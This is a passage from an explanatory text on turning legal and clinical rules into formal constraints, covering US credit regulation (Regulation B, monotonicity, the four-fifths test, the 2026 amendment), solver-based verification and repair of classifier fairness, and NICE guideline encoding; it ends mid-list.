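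The same technique can settle conflicts between rules if the rules themselves are soft. Giving the "denied boarding" rule a weight of 3 and the "no refund" rule a weight of 1 would get Finn his refund. Unlike ranks, however, weights add up. Suppose a contraindication has a weight of 5 and each recommendation has a weight of 1. If a patient falls under six recommendations for the drug, withholding it violates rules with a total weight of 6, while prescribing it violates a rule with a weight of 5, so the solver selects the contraindicated drug. The six recommendations might even be the same advice from six medical societies. To prevent this, the contraindication has to be a hard constraint or outweigh all the recommendations combined.

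Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which rule prevails. Hsia and colleagues use a weight of 1 unless "regulatory priorities specify otherwise", and for one experiment they themselves raised the weight on avoiding a penalty. That is reasonable in research, but in an audit it would let the auditor, or the company under audit, override a legal rule by changing a weight. Whoever has authority over the rules should set the weights, such as the tax agency that settled the home-sale conflict or the airline that wrote the refund policy. An auditor without that authority can still publish the weights and report which verdicts change when the weights are different.

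If nobody has settled a conflict, the checker should refer the case to a person and name the conflicting rules, which it can take from the unsatisfiable core. Bayless and colleagues found questions in the airline's policy that a person needed to decide, such as whether an exception for a death before the day of travel also covers a death on that day. Recording the answer as a new exception gives the next passenger in the same position the same result.

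## Credit rules as constraints on a scoring model

The guarantor rule was invented, but lenders in the United States must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the regulation. The act forbids lenders to discriminate on a "prohibited basis", which means race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the use of one's rights under consumer credit law. Several clauses of the regulation cover credit scoring systems. In the constraints below, M(x) is the score of applicant x, and a higher score is better for the applicant.

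### Barred inputs

The simplest constraint is a list. Under the official comments in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a variable but no other prohibited basis:

inputs(M) ∩ {race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, public assistance, use of credit rights} = ∅

This means that no model input is on the barred list. An auditor needs the list of inputs to check this, but not the loan files. The rule is stricter than the pair constraint, because a model that takes sex as an input but doesn't use it would treat matched pairs equally and still break the rule.

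Column names alone are not enough for the check. According to CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may consider whether there is a telephone in an applicant's home but not whether the applicant has a telephone listing. It may consider immigration status but not national origin. It may also consider marital status when working out what it could recover if the borrower defaults, for example where state law gives a spouse a share of the property.

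A neutral input can also stand in for a barred one, as attendance at a women's college does for sex. The amended comments forbid this only if the lender designed or applied the criterion "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. An auditor can measure how well an input predicts sex, but that is only a rough substitute for the legal test, because an almost perfect predictor may be lawful, while a weak one may be unlawful if the lender chose it to advantage or disadvantage one sex. The auditor can use this measurement to decide which inputs to ask about, but evidence of intention has to come from emails and design documents.

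Some models have hundreds of inputs, so software that could match them to the relevant laws would help. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, tried this on inputs named in the abstracts of published decision-tree studies. A language model extracted 1,749 inputs from 596 abstracts and sorted them into categories such as health or financial data. It then compared each input with passages on the same category from thirteen EU and US laws. Of the 9,256 input-law pairs, it labelled 2,329 as regulated with high confidence.

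A human reviewer checked a sample of the work at five stages. Each stage was between 76 and 94 percent accurate, but an error at any stage can spoil the final label:

0.94 × 0.92 × 0.76 × 0.80 × 0.79 ≈ 0.42

On this estimate, only about 967 of the 2,329 labels were right at every stage. The correction also doesn't account for inputs the system missed. Most of the thirteen laws concern privacy, and they don't include the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the system could not have found that a credit model may not use sex. An input labeled "regulated" may also be legal to use. The GDPR covers income data, for example, but lenders may still use it. Such a system could help an auditor decide which inputs to review, but its labels don't establish whether a model may legally use them.

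### Age and income

Regulation B counts applicants aged 62 or over as elderly. A scoring system may not assign a negative value to an elderly applicant's age. If the system awards points for age groups, the comments require it to give elderly applicants at least as many points as the most favoured younger group:

points(a) ≥ points(b) for every age a ≥ 62 and every age b < 62

Suppose a lender gives 5 points to applicants under 30, 25 points to those aged 30 to 44, 15 points to those aged 45 to 61, and 20 points to those 62 or older. This breaks the rule because the oldest group gets fewer points than applicants aged 30 to 44, even though it gets more than the other two groups. The low score for applicants aged 45 to 61 is allowed.

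For a points table, then, the constraint is exact. Many newer models have no separate points for age, so the natural translation is a pair constraint, under which changing only an applicant's age from below 62 to 62 or more must never lower the score. This can be stricter than the regulation. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties and another for everyone older. A 25-year-old might get 210 points on the first card while a 70-year-old with an identical record gets 195 on the second, which violates the pair constraint. But the comments treat such a system as not scoring age at all, because the second card covers a wide age range. A system with a separate card for people over 62 would count as scoring age. The comments give examples of wide and narrow ranges but no numerical cutoff between them.

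The permission to use age also depends on the system being "demonstrably and statistically sound". Lenders must revalidate it often enough to meet professional standards, but the regulation sets no interval. An auditor who encodes this as "revalidated within the past 12 months" has a checkable rule, but a lender could satisfy it with a poor validation.

Income is harder to encode because a lender may not discount it for coming from a part-time job or a pension, but may consider how likely it is to continue. Two applicants who each earn $3,000 a month, one from a full-time job and one from a part-time job, should therefore get the same score unless their actual circumstances differ, such as when one has a contract about to end. Under the comments, aggregate statistics can't justify a difference in score, but a machine learning model relies on such statistics if it has learned that part-time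 workers default more often. Lenders can avoid this problem because the comments also allow them to score total stated income without assessing its reliability. The auditor then only has to confirm that the model receives the total and nothing about the sources.

Other clauses vary just as much:

| Clause | Constraint | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of a completed application | notice date − completion date ≤ 30 days | When the lender had all the information it normally considers |
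| The lender may not use statistics on the likelihood of having children | No such statistic among the inputs | Whether other inputs carry the same information |
| The lender may count an applicant's jobs, but not sources of retirement income | "Number of income sources" covers jobs only | Little, if the lender documents the input |

### Reasons for refusal

A refused applicant is entitled to reasons, though some lenders may wait until the applicant asks. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. It does not allow the lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

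A computer can check that every stated reason corresponds to an input of the model. It can also check an automatic refusal, because a lender that refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, for example, must give the bankruptcy as the reason. To find the "principal" reasons behind a score, however, the lender needs a method. The comments accept two, both of which compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average among applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and Gita scores 170:

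| Factor | Gita | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, everyone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 50 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Late payments | 60 | 70 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| Time at address | 15 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Savings | 75 | 55 | none | 60 | none |

Debt is the first reason under both methods. If the letter gives two reasons, the second is time at address under one method and late payments under the other. Both letters comply, so a constraint that accepts only one would wrongly flag the other.

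The calculation works because each factor has its own points. In a model where the effect of debt depends on savings, debt has no fixed points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution. Estimation methods can disagree, and a lender could pick one that hides an embarrassing reason. The comments allow any method with results "substantially similar" to those of the two above, but do not define that term. In September 2023 guidance, the CFPB said that lenders using AI may not choose reasons from its sample form if those reasons are inaccurate. The comments on accuracy lead to the same conclusion.

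### Monotonicity

Anyone who reads "debt too high" will assume that less debt would have helped, or at least would not have hurt. A model trained only for accuracy does not guarantee this. It might give Gita 170 points when her debt payments are 45 percent of her income, 160 at 40 percent and 205 at 30 percent. If she pays off some debt and reapplies at 40 percent, her score falls. Monotonicity excludes such cases:

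M(x) ≤ M(x′) whenever x′ has less debt than x and is otherwise identical

With this constraint, paying off debt can never lower her score if nothing else changes. The constraint does not show that debt was the main reason for the refusal or that paying it off would be enough for approval.

Lenders also want monotonicity because a model without it is hard to defend. According to Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, the staff who validate models would reject a scorecard on which heavier use of a credit limit lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. Tan also calls monotonicity a requirement of regulated credit scoring, but is inconsistent about its source. In one place Tan attributes the requirement to guidance from US bank supervisors, and in another writes that the guidance only calls for models that are conceptually sound, explainable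 and open to challenge, and that a monotonic score is a standard way to meet those demands. Regulation B imposes an ordering for elderly applicants' age, but none for debt or late payments. Its comments let a lender give "length of residence" as a reason for denying credit without saying whether the period was too long or too short. An auditor should therefore report a score that improves as debt rises as a breach of the lender's own standards, unless some other law requires the ordering.

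Traditional scorecards make monotonicity easy to check because they are additive:

M(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f turns one input into points, so the auditor can check each column of points for changes in the wrong direction. Monotonic additive models keep this form but learn each f with a small neural network that is constrained never to reverse direction. Because each factor still has its own contribution, these models also suit the methods for choosing reasons. However, a purely additive model cannot let large savings reduce the effect of high debt. Many lenders now use boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can enforce a direction for each input while still allowing such interactions. Proving that an ordinary neural network is monotonic is much harder.

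Tan measured how much the constraint reduces accuracy on data from 458,913 American Express customers. The metric is the average of a score for how well the model ranks customers by risk and the share of defaults that it places in the riskiest 4 percent.

| Inputs | Direction constraints | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 188 columns | none | 0.783 |
| 87 columns | on every column | about 0.769 |
| 15 summaries of payment and risk histories | on every summary | about 0.693 |

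The drop of 0.014 in the second row combines the effect of monotonicity with the effect of removing 101 columns that had no clear direction. Most of the much larger drop in the third row presumably comes from reducing the data to 15 numbers. Tan also cites an earlier study on artificial data in which the constraint lowered a common measure of ranking accuracy by less than 0.0017. The true relationships in that data were monotonic, so the constraint had little to remove.

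Some useful information cannot satisfy the constraint. Suppose a model penalizes volatile balances, and a customer owes nothing in one month and $1,000 in the next. Owing $1,000 in both months would remove the volatility and could improve the score, even though the customer would owe more. Each of Tan's 15 summaries includes a volatility measure with no fixed direction, so even the third model is not strictly monotonic. Removing those measures reduced performance by another 0.009 to 0.010.

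The unconstrained model's score moved in the wrong direction in 9.1 to 15.2 percent of the tests in which Tan raised an input. Many refusal letters could therefore give applicants advice that makes their scores worse, so a loss of about 0.014 seems acceptable. However, Tan took the "right" directions from the training data. Two of the 15 histories ran opposite to the usual direction in one group of customers, and four did in another. An auditor should ask a lender who sets directions this way to justify each one, because the constraint might only preserve a quirk of the data.

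### The four-fifths test

Unlike these constraints, the four-fifths test compares approval rates between groups, and it is the best-known test that does. It divides a group's approval rate by the highest group's rate and requires a ratio of at least 0.8. If a lender approves 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and the lender fails.

The test comes from employment. In 1978, US federal agencies issued guidelines that generally treated a lower ratio in hiring as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders and their consultants borrowed the threshold, although Regulation B does not contain it. Even the employment guidelines did not treat a low ratio as proof of unlawful discrimination, and they warned about small numbers. The following table shows why:

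| Applicants in each group | Men approved | Women approved | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | fail |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | pass |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 0.75 | fail |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.83 | pass |

With 20 applicants in each group, a single approval changes the result. If every applicant had a 50 percent chance of approval regardless of sex, a lender this small would still fail the test about 46 percent of the time. A lender with 2,000 applicants in each group would almost never fail by chance. But the large lender in the last row passes with a gap of ten percentage points, far too big to be a coincidence. An auditor should therefore report the gap and a statistical significance test along with the ratio.

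The result also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If two groups have approval rates of 98 and 94 percent, the ratio is 0.96, which passes easily, yet the second group is three times as likely to be refused. The group data may also be unreliable, because lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race outside home loans, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

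### The 2026 amendment

From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", better known as disparate impact. A practice neutral on its face could violate the act if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender could not justify it. A failed four-fifths test could prompt an inquiry, but the inquiry could not be fully automated because a person had to judge the lender's justification.

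On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule removing the effects test, effective 21 July. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test. The agency mainly argues that the act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed effects-based claims under other statutes. The earlier rule was based on congressional committee reports, one of which stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* cites 50 years of contrary authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this act allows effects-based claims.

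Two lawsuits challenge the rule, but the amended text applies unless a court sets it aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

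Two plaintiffs in the first case sell services that test lending for bias and expect to lose business. Other laws still apply, so National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* is too broad when it says banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. Some states allow them too, including New Jersey, whose rules on disparate impact, adopted in December 2025, extend to lending.

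The same ratio of 0.75 between women and men can therefore mean different things:

| Loan | What the ratio means |
|---|---|
| Personal loans, June 2026 | Possible violation under Regulation B's old text |
| Personal loans, August 2026 | No violation of the amended Regulation B without intentional discrimination |
| Personal loans in New Jersey, August 2026 | Possible violation of state law |
| Home loans, August 2026 | Possible violation of the Fair Housing Act |

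An encoded audit needs the type of loan, the state and the date of the decision to interpret the ratio. It is better to keep the population constraint and record which law supports it, and for what period, than to delete it. Other laws still use the constraint, and a court could restore the old text.

The amendment also affects lenders that build a population constraint into training. The comments forbid using neutral criteria as proxies intended to disadvantage a group or to *advantage* one. A lender that adds an input because it raises women's approval rates might break this rule while improving its four-fifths ratio. Removing an input because it lowers those rates might also break the rule, but this is less clear. The two requirements could conflict for a home loan, and a lawyer should settle the question before anyone adjusts the model.

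### Credit scoring in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

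The duties include neither a list of prohibited inputs like the one in Regulation B nor a numerical threshold for approval rates. An auditor can easily encode a check for whether a log exists, but not for whether the examination for bias was adequate. Comparing approval rates still matters because separate EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination by race and sex in access to goods and services. A lender can try to justify a difference in those rates.

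EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated credit decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula is not enough, and suggested that a company might instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. An auditor who can rerun the model can check such an explanation directly.

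## Proving that a classifier obeys a constraint

Tan looked for breaches of monotonicity by raising one input at a time and checking how the score changed. A test like this can miss rare breaches. If a model breaches monotonicity on one in a million possible applications, an auditor who tries 100,000 random ones has about a 90 percent chance of finding no breach.

To prove that a model never breaks a constraint, the auditor usually writes the model as a set of equations and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks it. An "unsat" result proves that no such input exists. If the solver finds one, the auditor can run the model on it to confirm the violation.

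### Turning a network into linear cases

Most of the neural networks in this research consist of units called ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Because a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, a network of ReLUs is a patchwork of linear pieces. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs, whose score should never fall as x rises:

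f(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.5 × ReLU(x − 2)

| Range of x | First ReLU | Second ReLU | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | x | 0 | x |
| Above 2 | x | x − 2 | 3 − 0.5x |

To check monotonicity, the auditor uses the solver to look for two inputs with x < x′ and f(x) > f(x′). It can return 2 and 4, because f(2) = 2 and f(4) = 1. Spot checks could easily miss this violation, since the scores rise across 0, 1 and 2, and comparing 0 with 4 also shows a rise, from 0 to 1. If x is restricted to values between 0 and 2, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves that the network is monotonic on that range. Every proof of this kind holds only for the range of inputs the auditor specified.

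Three cases are easy to list, but a network with 318 ReLUs could have up to 2³¹⁸ cases, a 96-digit number, so solvers must rule out large groups of them at once. An SMT solver does this by deriving contradictions. The alternative is a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) encodes each ReLU with four variables: its input t, its output a, a leftover b, and a switch z that is 0 or 1.

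t = a − b, with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

if z = 1, then a = 0; if z = 0, then b = 0

When x is 4, the second ReLU above has t = 2, so a = 2 and b = 0. When x is 1, it has t = −1, so a = 0 and b = 1. An integer-programming solver can also search for the largest violation instead of any violation. For inputs from 0 to 4, the largest fall in the score is 1.

A faster method, interval bound propagation, computes only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1:

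y = 1 − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

Each ReLU can reach 14, so the method gives a lower bound of −1.8 on the output. But no input makes both ReLUs reach 14 together, and the true minimum is −0.6. If the formula began with 2 instead of 1, the true minimum would be 0.4 but the bound would be −0.8, so the method could not prove that the output is always positive. The verifier would then have to split the input range into smaller pieces and try again, or report the case as undecided.

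### Two linked copies

The monotonicity query used f twice, once for x and once for x′. Individual fairness also compares two predictions, so it needs two copies of the model as well:

for all x, s and s′: f(x, s) = f(x, s′)

Here x stands for all the unprotected attributes, and s and s′ are two values of the protected ones. Both copies of the classifier receive the same x, and the solver searches for a case in which their outputs differ.

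Some studies allow the two scores to differ slightly, and Akash and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.05. A tolerance on scores does not quite match a rule about decisions. If a lender approves scores above 0.50, a woman with 0.48 and an otherwise identical man with 0.52 get different decisions, but their scores are within the tolerance. Scores of 0.10 and 0.20 are outside the tolerance, even though the lender would refuse both people. An auditor should therefore check the decision if the law concerns decisions.

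An early tool, FairSquare (2017), defined fairness in terms of the probabilities of a program's results. Fairify checks individual fairness, as defined earlier, by applying an SMT solver to pairs of inputs. It divides the input space into partitions and checks them one by one. Zhang and Sun (2025) report in *Correct-By-Construction* that Fairify found violations in 19 of 25 commonly used classifiers and could not decide the other six, so it proved none of them fair. One of the classifiers used Adult, a set of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000. Fairify got through only 21 of that classifier's 16,000 partitions in about three hours, finding violations in 15 and leaving six undecided. A single violation disproves the claim that the model is always fair, but this result cannot show how common violations are.

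Akash and colleagues compared their integer-programming method with Fairify on 20 networks of 10 to 318 neurons. Twelve used the Adult data, and eight used a Portuguese bank's marketing records to predict which customers would open a term deposit. The new method found violations in 18 networks and Fairify in 15. The new method was also usually faster. On one Adult network, it took an average of half a second to find the first violation, while Fairify took 81 seconds.

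The paper describes the other two networks as certified fair, yet it also reports that Fairify found violations in both. At least one of these findings must be wrong, unless the two tools checked different properties. An auditor can easily check a reported violation by running the network on the two inputs. A certificate is harder to check, so an auditor should ask for evidence that the solver finished and returned "unsat". If a search reaches its time limit (100 seconds in this study) without finding a violation, one may still exist.

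Some violations are also much worse than others. Akash and colleagues divide the score into 20 equal bands and count how many bands one profile can reach when only its protected attributes change. They call a profile that reaches several bands a discrimination cluster. In six of the 12 Adult networks, they found profiles that could reach all 20 bands. The solver finds the first violation, and a randomized search then looks for worse ones, so the true maximum in the other networks may be higher than reported.

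### Training a fair network and repairing an unfair one

Because a trained network is difficult to verify, Zhang and Sun start with an untrained one. With weights close to zero, a network gives everyone nearly the same score, so its fairness is easy to prove. Fairify verified six such networks in 2 to 38 minutes each. The training procedure then sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a different value at random, at a rate intended to make the attribute's effects on the network's weights cancel out on average.

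The networks had 124 hidden units and were trained on six datasets covering income, bank marketing, credit, reoffending, health and law school. Changing the protected attribute never changed their predictions on the test records, whereas after ordinary training, changing gender altered the prediction for 74 percent of the law school records. On the census data, the new procedure took only 2 percent longer than ordinary training. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, mostly because of the reoffending data, where it fell from 72.5 to 67.8 percent.

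In their main theorem, Zhang and Sun prove only that a network is *expected* to remain fair after an update, on average over random replacements. This is weaker than the certification they claim for the trained networks. They did not run Fairify on the networks again after training. An auditor should ask for that check, although it might not finish, judging by Fairify's record with trained networks.

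Ma and colleagues repair networks that are already unfair. They choose 100 training records and consider, for each one, everyone who differs from that person only in protected attributes. The repair has two steps:

1. Adjust the earlier layers so that the bounds on their outputs become narrower for each of these 100 sets of people.
2. Use integer programming to find the smallest change to the final layer that puts everyone in the same set on the same side of the decision threshold.

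The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Before the repair, an average of 9.2 percent of the 100 sets contained people who got different decisions. Afterwards, provably none did, but the proof covers only the people in those sets. Across the full datasets, the share of people with a violation fell from 10.6 to 0.4 percent on average. For race in the Adult data, however, it was still 1.5 percent, or about 720 of the 48,842 people.

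Retraining a classifier without such a proof can increase violations. Akash and colleagues retrained one network, originally trained on the Adult dataset, on examples of its own discrimination. A search of the same length then found about 3,090 violations, up from about 2,070.

### Hard constraints and soft penalties

Flinkow and colleagues build a rule into training as a penalty, while Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel make it a hard constraint in *SaDe*. Their algorithm uses the solver to turn a statement about all inputs into a condition on the model's weights. For example, if the number 1.5 in the small network above becomes an adjustable weight w, the slope beyond x = 2 is 1 − w. The score then never falls as long as w is at most 1, so nobody has to check individual inputs.

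At each step, SaDe calculates which direction to change the weights in to reduce the prediction error. The solver then searches a small region in that direction for weights that obey the constraint on every input within the allowed range. Among those, it picks the weights that fit the most examples from a small set of training data. If it finds none within five seconds, the algorithm turns back and tries another region.

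The table compares SaDe with a penalty method on three tasks. "Violations" means the share of training examples with a rule-breaking input close by.

| Task | Rule | Violations, penalty | Violations, SaDe | Performance, penalty | Performance, SaDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre, 793 songs | Beatles songs are pop or rock | 8.9% | 0% | 82.9% correct | 80.8% correct |
| Loan approval, 614 applications | Refuse anyone with no credit history and an income below $5,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.4% correct | 78.0% correct |
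| Household spending, 1,000 households | Total spending is at most income, and going out at most 5% of it | 77.5% | 0% | Squared error 243 | Squared error 192 |

None of the performance differences was statistically significant. SaDe took between 1.6 and 27 times as long to train, and it works only for linear models so far, because solvers are too slow for neural networks.

The loan rule did not need SaDe, since the penalty already removed every violation. An even simpler method, which overrides any forbidden prediction afterwards, worked equally well on the loan and music tasks. This method does not suit the spending task, because predicted expenses that exceed the household's income can be reduced in many ways.

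Overriding has the same problem with monotonicity and individual fairness. When Gita pays off debt and her score falls from 170 to 160, neither score is wrong by itself, so a filter that checks predictions one at a time has nothing to correct. A lender could enforce the guarantor rule with a filter, but constraints on pairs of predictions require a model whose structure or training guarantees them, or a proof afterwards that the model satisfies them.

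### Moving a threshold to meet a safety rule

Tree models are often easier to verify than neural networks. In a random forest, many decision trees vote on the outcome, and each branch depends on a yes-or-no condition such as "blood oxygen is at most 75 percent". *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) encodes these conditions for a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables. On eight safety rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, checking a decision tree took between 4 seconds and 5 minutes per rule. An SMT-based verifier for neural networks took between one minute and six hours on six of the rules and had not finished the other two after 12 hours.

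Gisolfi also applied the method to alarms for hospital patients. The model, a forest of 10 decision trees, classified each alarm as one a nurse could handle or one that needed a doctor. It was trained on vital signs from intensive care and step-down units in Pittsburgh. One safety rule required a high-severity alert whenever blood oxygen was 75 percent or lower.

Suppose the forest raises this alert when at least five trees vote for it. The solver searches for a patient with blood oxygen of 75 percent or lower and fewer than five votes. If it finds one with three votes, the hospital can lower the threshold to three and run the search again. Once the search returns "unsat", the forest obeys the rule without retraining. The highest threshold that passes is the best choice, because it causes the fewest false alarms.

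The number of unnecessary alerts this method produces depends heavily on the rules. A threshold of zero would satisfy all of them because a doctor would be called for every patient, much as a lender can comply with the guarantor rule by refusing everybody. Another of Gisolfi's rules, as printed, requires an alert when the heart rate is 130 or *lower*, which includes nearly every healthy person. This is presumably a misprint for "higher", but a solver would enforce it as written and could lower the threshold until almost every patient triggered an alert.

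Gisolfi's proofs also cover only patients whose measurements are close to those in the 837 training records. This restriction keeps patients with impossible measurements from lowering the threshold, but it excludes real patients with very unusual vital signs, who may most need a doctor.

### Questions about one decision

An investigator reviewing a disputed decision may need only answers to hypothetical questions, not a proof about every input. Judson and colleagues translate the whole decision program into a logical formula to answer questions like the two they used to distinguish the three self-driving cars. They write the facts in the log as equations, which the investigator changes or relaxes to describe a hypothetical case.

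In Cleo's case, the log contains "debt = 1,900". Rerunning the model with a debt of $1,400 tests only one alternative, but the investigator can replace the equation with a range:

0 ≤ debt ≤ 1,600

The investigator can then ask a "might" question, whether the lender would approve her at *some* debt in this range, and a "would" question, whether it would approve her at *every* debt in the range. If the answer to the first is no, changing her debt to an amount in the range would not have been enough to get her the loan. If the answer to the first is yes but the answer to the second is no, the lender would approve her at some debts under the limit and refuse her at others. The investigator could then ask the solver for a debt at which the lender still refuses her.

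A person still has to decide what to ask next, but the method also covers the code around the model. A proof about the decision tree alone would not reveal the error in one of Judson and colleagues' examples, where the tree is correct but the surrounding program uses it wrongly, so a patient gets the wrong health-risk category.

### Impossible people and proxies

The inputs that a solver checks need not resemble real people. The Adult dataset, for example, records sex and family relationship separately. If the solver changes only a married man's sex, the result is a woman whose relationship is listed as "husband". A proof that also covers such records is harmlessly stronger than necessary, but a violation that the solver finds may involve only people who could not exist.

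The number of violations can be a poor guide to how many people they affect. In one of Gisolfi's forests for the Adult data, the solver found 1,386 distinct ways the model favoured White men over otherwise identical White women, and 25 ways it did the reverse. Each is a region of the input space, which may contain many real people or none. When Gisolfi checked 40,700 test records against the known violations of ten forests, between 1 and 303 records per forest fell into such a region.

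Tests on random inputs can overstate or understate how often a classifier violates a constraint on real data. Before Ma and colleagues repaired their networks, changing age altered the prediction for 6.7 percent of random inputs in the bank marketing task, but only 1.1 percent of real customers. In the reoffending task, changing age altered the prediction for 10.9 percent of random inputs and 44.9 percent of real defendants. An auditor should report the rates for both random inputs and real people.

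Gisolfi suggests excluding unrealistic inputs either by adding rules against impossible combinations, such as an executive who has never worked, or by searching only near the training data, as in the hospital example. Rules seem safer for a legal audit, as long as they exclude only impossible cases, because the law also protects unusual people.

Proxies are a more serious problem. A lender can satisfy the individual fairness formula for sex without any solver by not giving the model that input, which US lenders already have to do for every protected trait except age. If the model then refuses everyone who attended a women's college, the two linked copies still always agree, because the formula compares a woman who attended such a college with a man who did too. The model is provably fair under the formula, even though nearly everyone it refuses for this reason is a woman.

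The man in this comparison is about as unrealistic as the female husband. A more realistic comparison would change the college along with the sex, and an auditor can encode this by letting both inputs differ between the two copies. Someone then has to decide which inputs should change together, which is fairly clear for a women's college but much less so for occupation or working hours. Those differ between men and women on average and may also bear on whether someone can repay a loan. The solver can check either version, but it cannot determine which one the law requires.

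## Clinical guidelines as constraints on medical advice

Unlike a lender legally bound by Regulation B, a doctor may be right to depart from a clinical guideline. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for England and Wales. Its *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026) tells doctors when to test or refer people who might have cancer. It states that applying its recommendations is "not mandatory" and that doctors remain responsible for making decisions that suit the individual patient. An auditor who turns such a guideline into constraints on a chatbot's advice therefore has to decide which departures count as violations.

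### How strongly a recommendation binds

The verb in a recommendation shows how strong it is. According to NICE's *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, a chapter of its manual, committees write "offer" when they believe that the vast majority of practitioners and patients would choose the treatment. They write "consider" when the benefits and harms are closer and some people would decline. "Must" signals a legal duty or serious consequences if a doctor ignores the recommendation. An auditor could encode the verbs like this:

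| Wording | Constraint on the advice |
|---|---|
| Must | It includes the action |
| Offer | It includes the action, or a reason for leaving it out |
| Consider | It mentions the option, but need not recommend it |
| Do not offer | It leaves out the action, or gives a reason for including it |

Patients can refuse what a doctor offers. An audit that checks the patient's record for a scan, rather than for an offer of one, would count every refusal as a violation.

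Asking for a reason has a precedent in a UK osteoporosis guideline. *The key to wording used in this guideline*, from the National Osteoporosis Guideline Group (NOGG), suggests that adherence to a strong recommendation could serve as a measure of quality, and that a clinician who departs from one should record why. A computer can check that a reason was recorded, but a clinician has to judge whether it is a good one.

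Laboratory thresholds look easier to encode. For people with persistent symptoms of ovarian cancer, NICE recommends an urgent ultrasound scan if the level of a blood protein, CA125, reaches a threshold that depends on age. The threshold is 35 units per millilitre for people in their forties, 31 in their fifties, 24 in their sixties, 25 in their seventies and 31 from the age of 80. For people in their sixties, the constraint is:

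(symptoms and 60 ≤ age ≤ 69 and CA125 ≥ 24) → urgent ultrasound

A program with a single threshold of 35 would miss a 65-year-old with a level of 30.

Other thresholds are incomplete. The table for PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer, lists numbers only for ages 40 to 79, and "Use clinical judgement" for everyone else. For bowel cancer, doctors should refer adults whose stool test shows at least 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram, but should not delay a referral because of a lower result if they have a strong clinical concern. A constraint can therefore require a referral at or above this threshold but must not forbid one below it.

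Guidelines often omit contraindications, which are reasons not to give a treatment to a particular patient. NICE usually leaves them out because prescribers can find them in the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines. If the constraints come only from the guideline, a model's advice can satisfy them even when it gives a recommended drug to someone who must not take it, so the auditor has to encode the formulary as well.

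### From a recommendation to a patient

Programmers have been making guidelines executable for decades. In Arden Syntax, a format from around 1990, each module holds the logic for one decision, such as whether to warn a doctor when a test result arrives. Clinical Quality Language, a more recent standard, lets a hospital use the same definitions to alert doctors and to measure the quality of care afterwards. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, note that Arden Syntax and similar formats require extensive encoding by hand. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, do it instead, using NICE's advice on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer. The model works in three steps:

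1. It lists the medical terms in the text, such as symptoms and scans.
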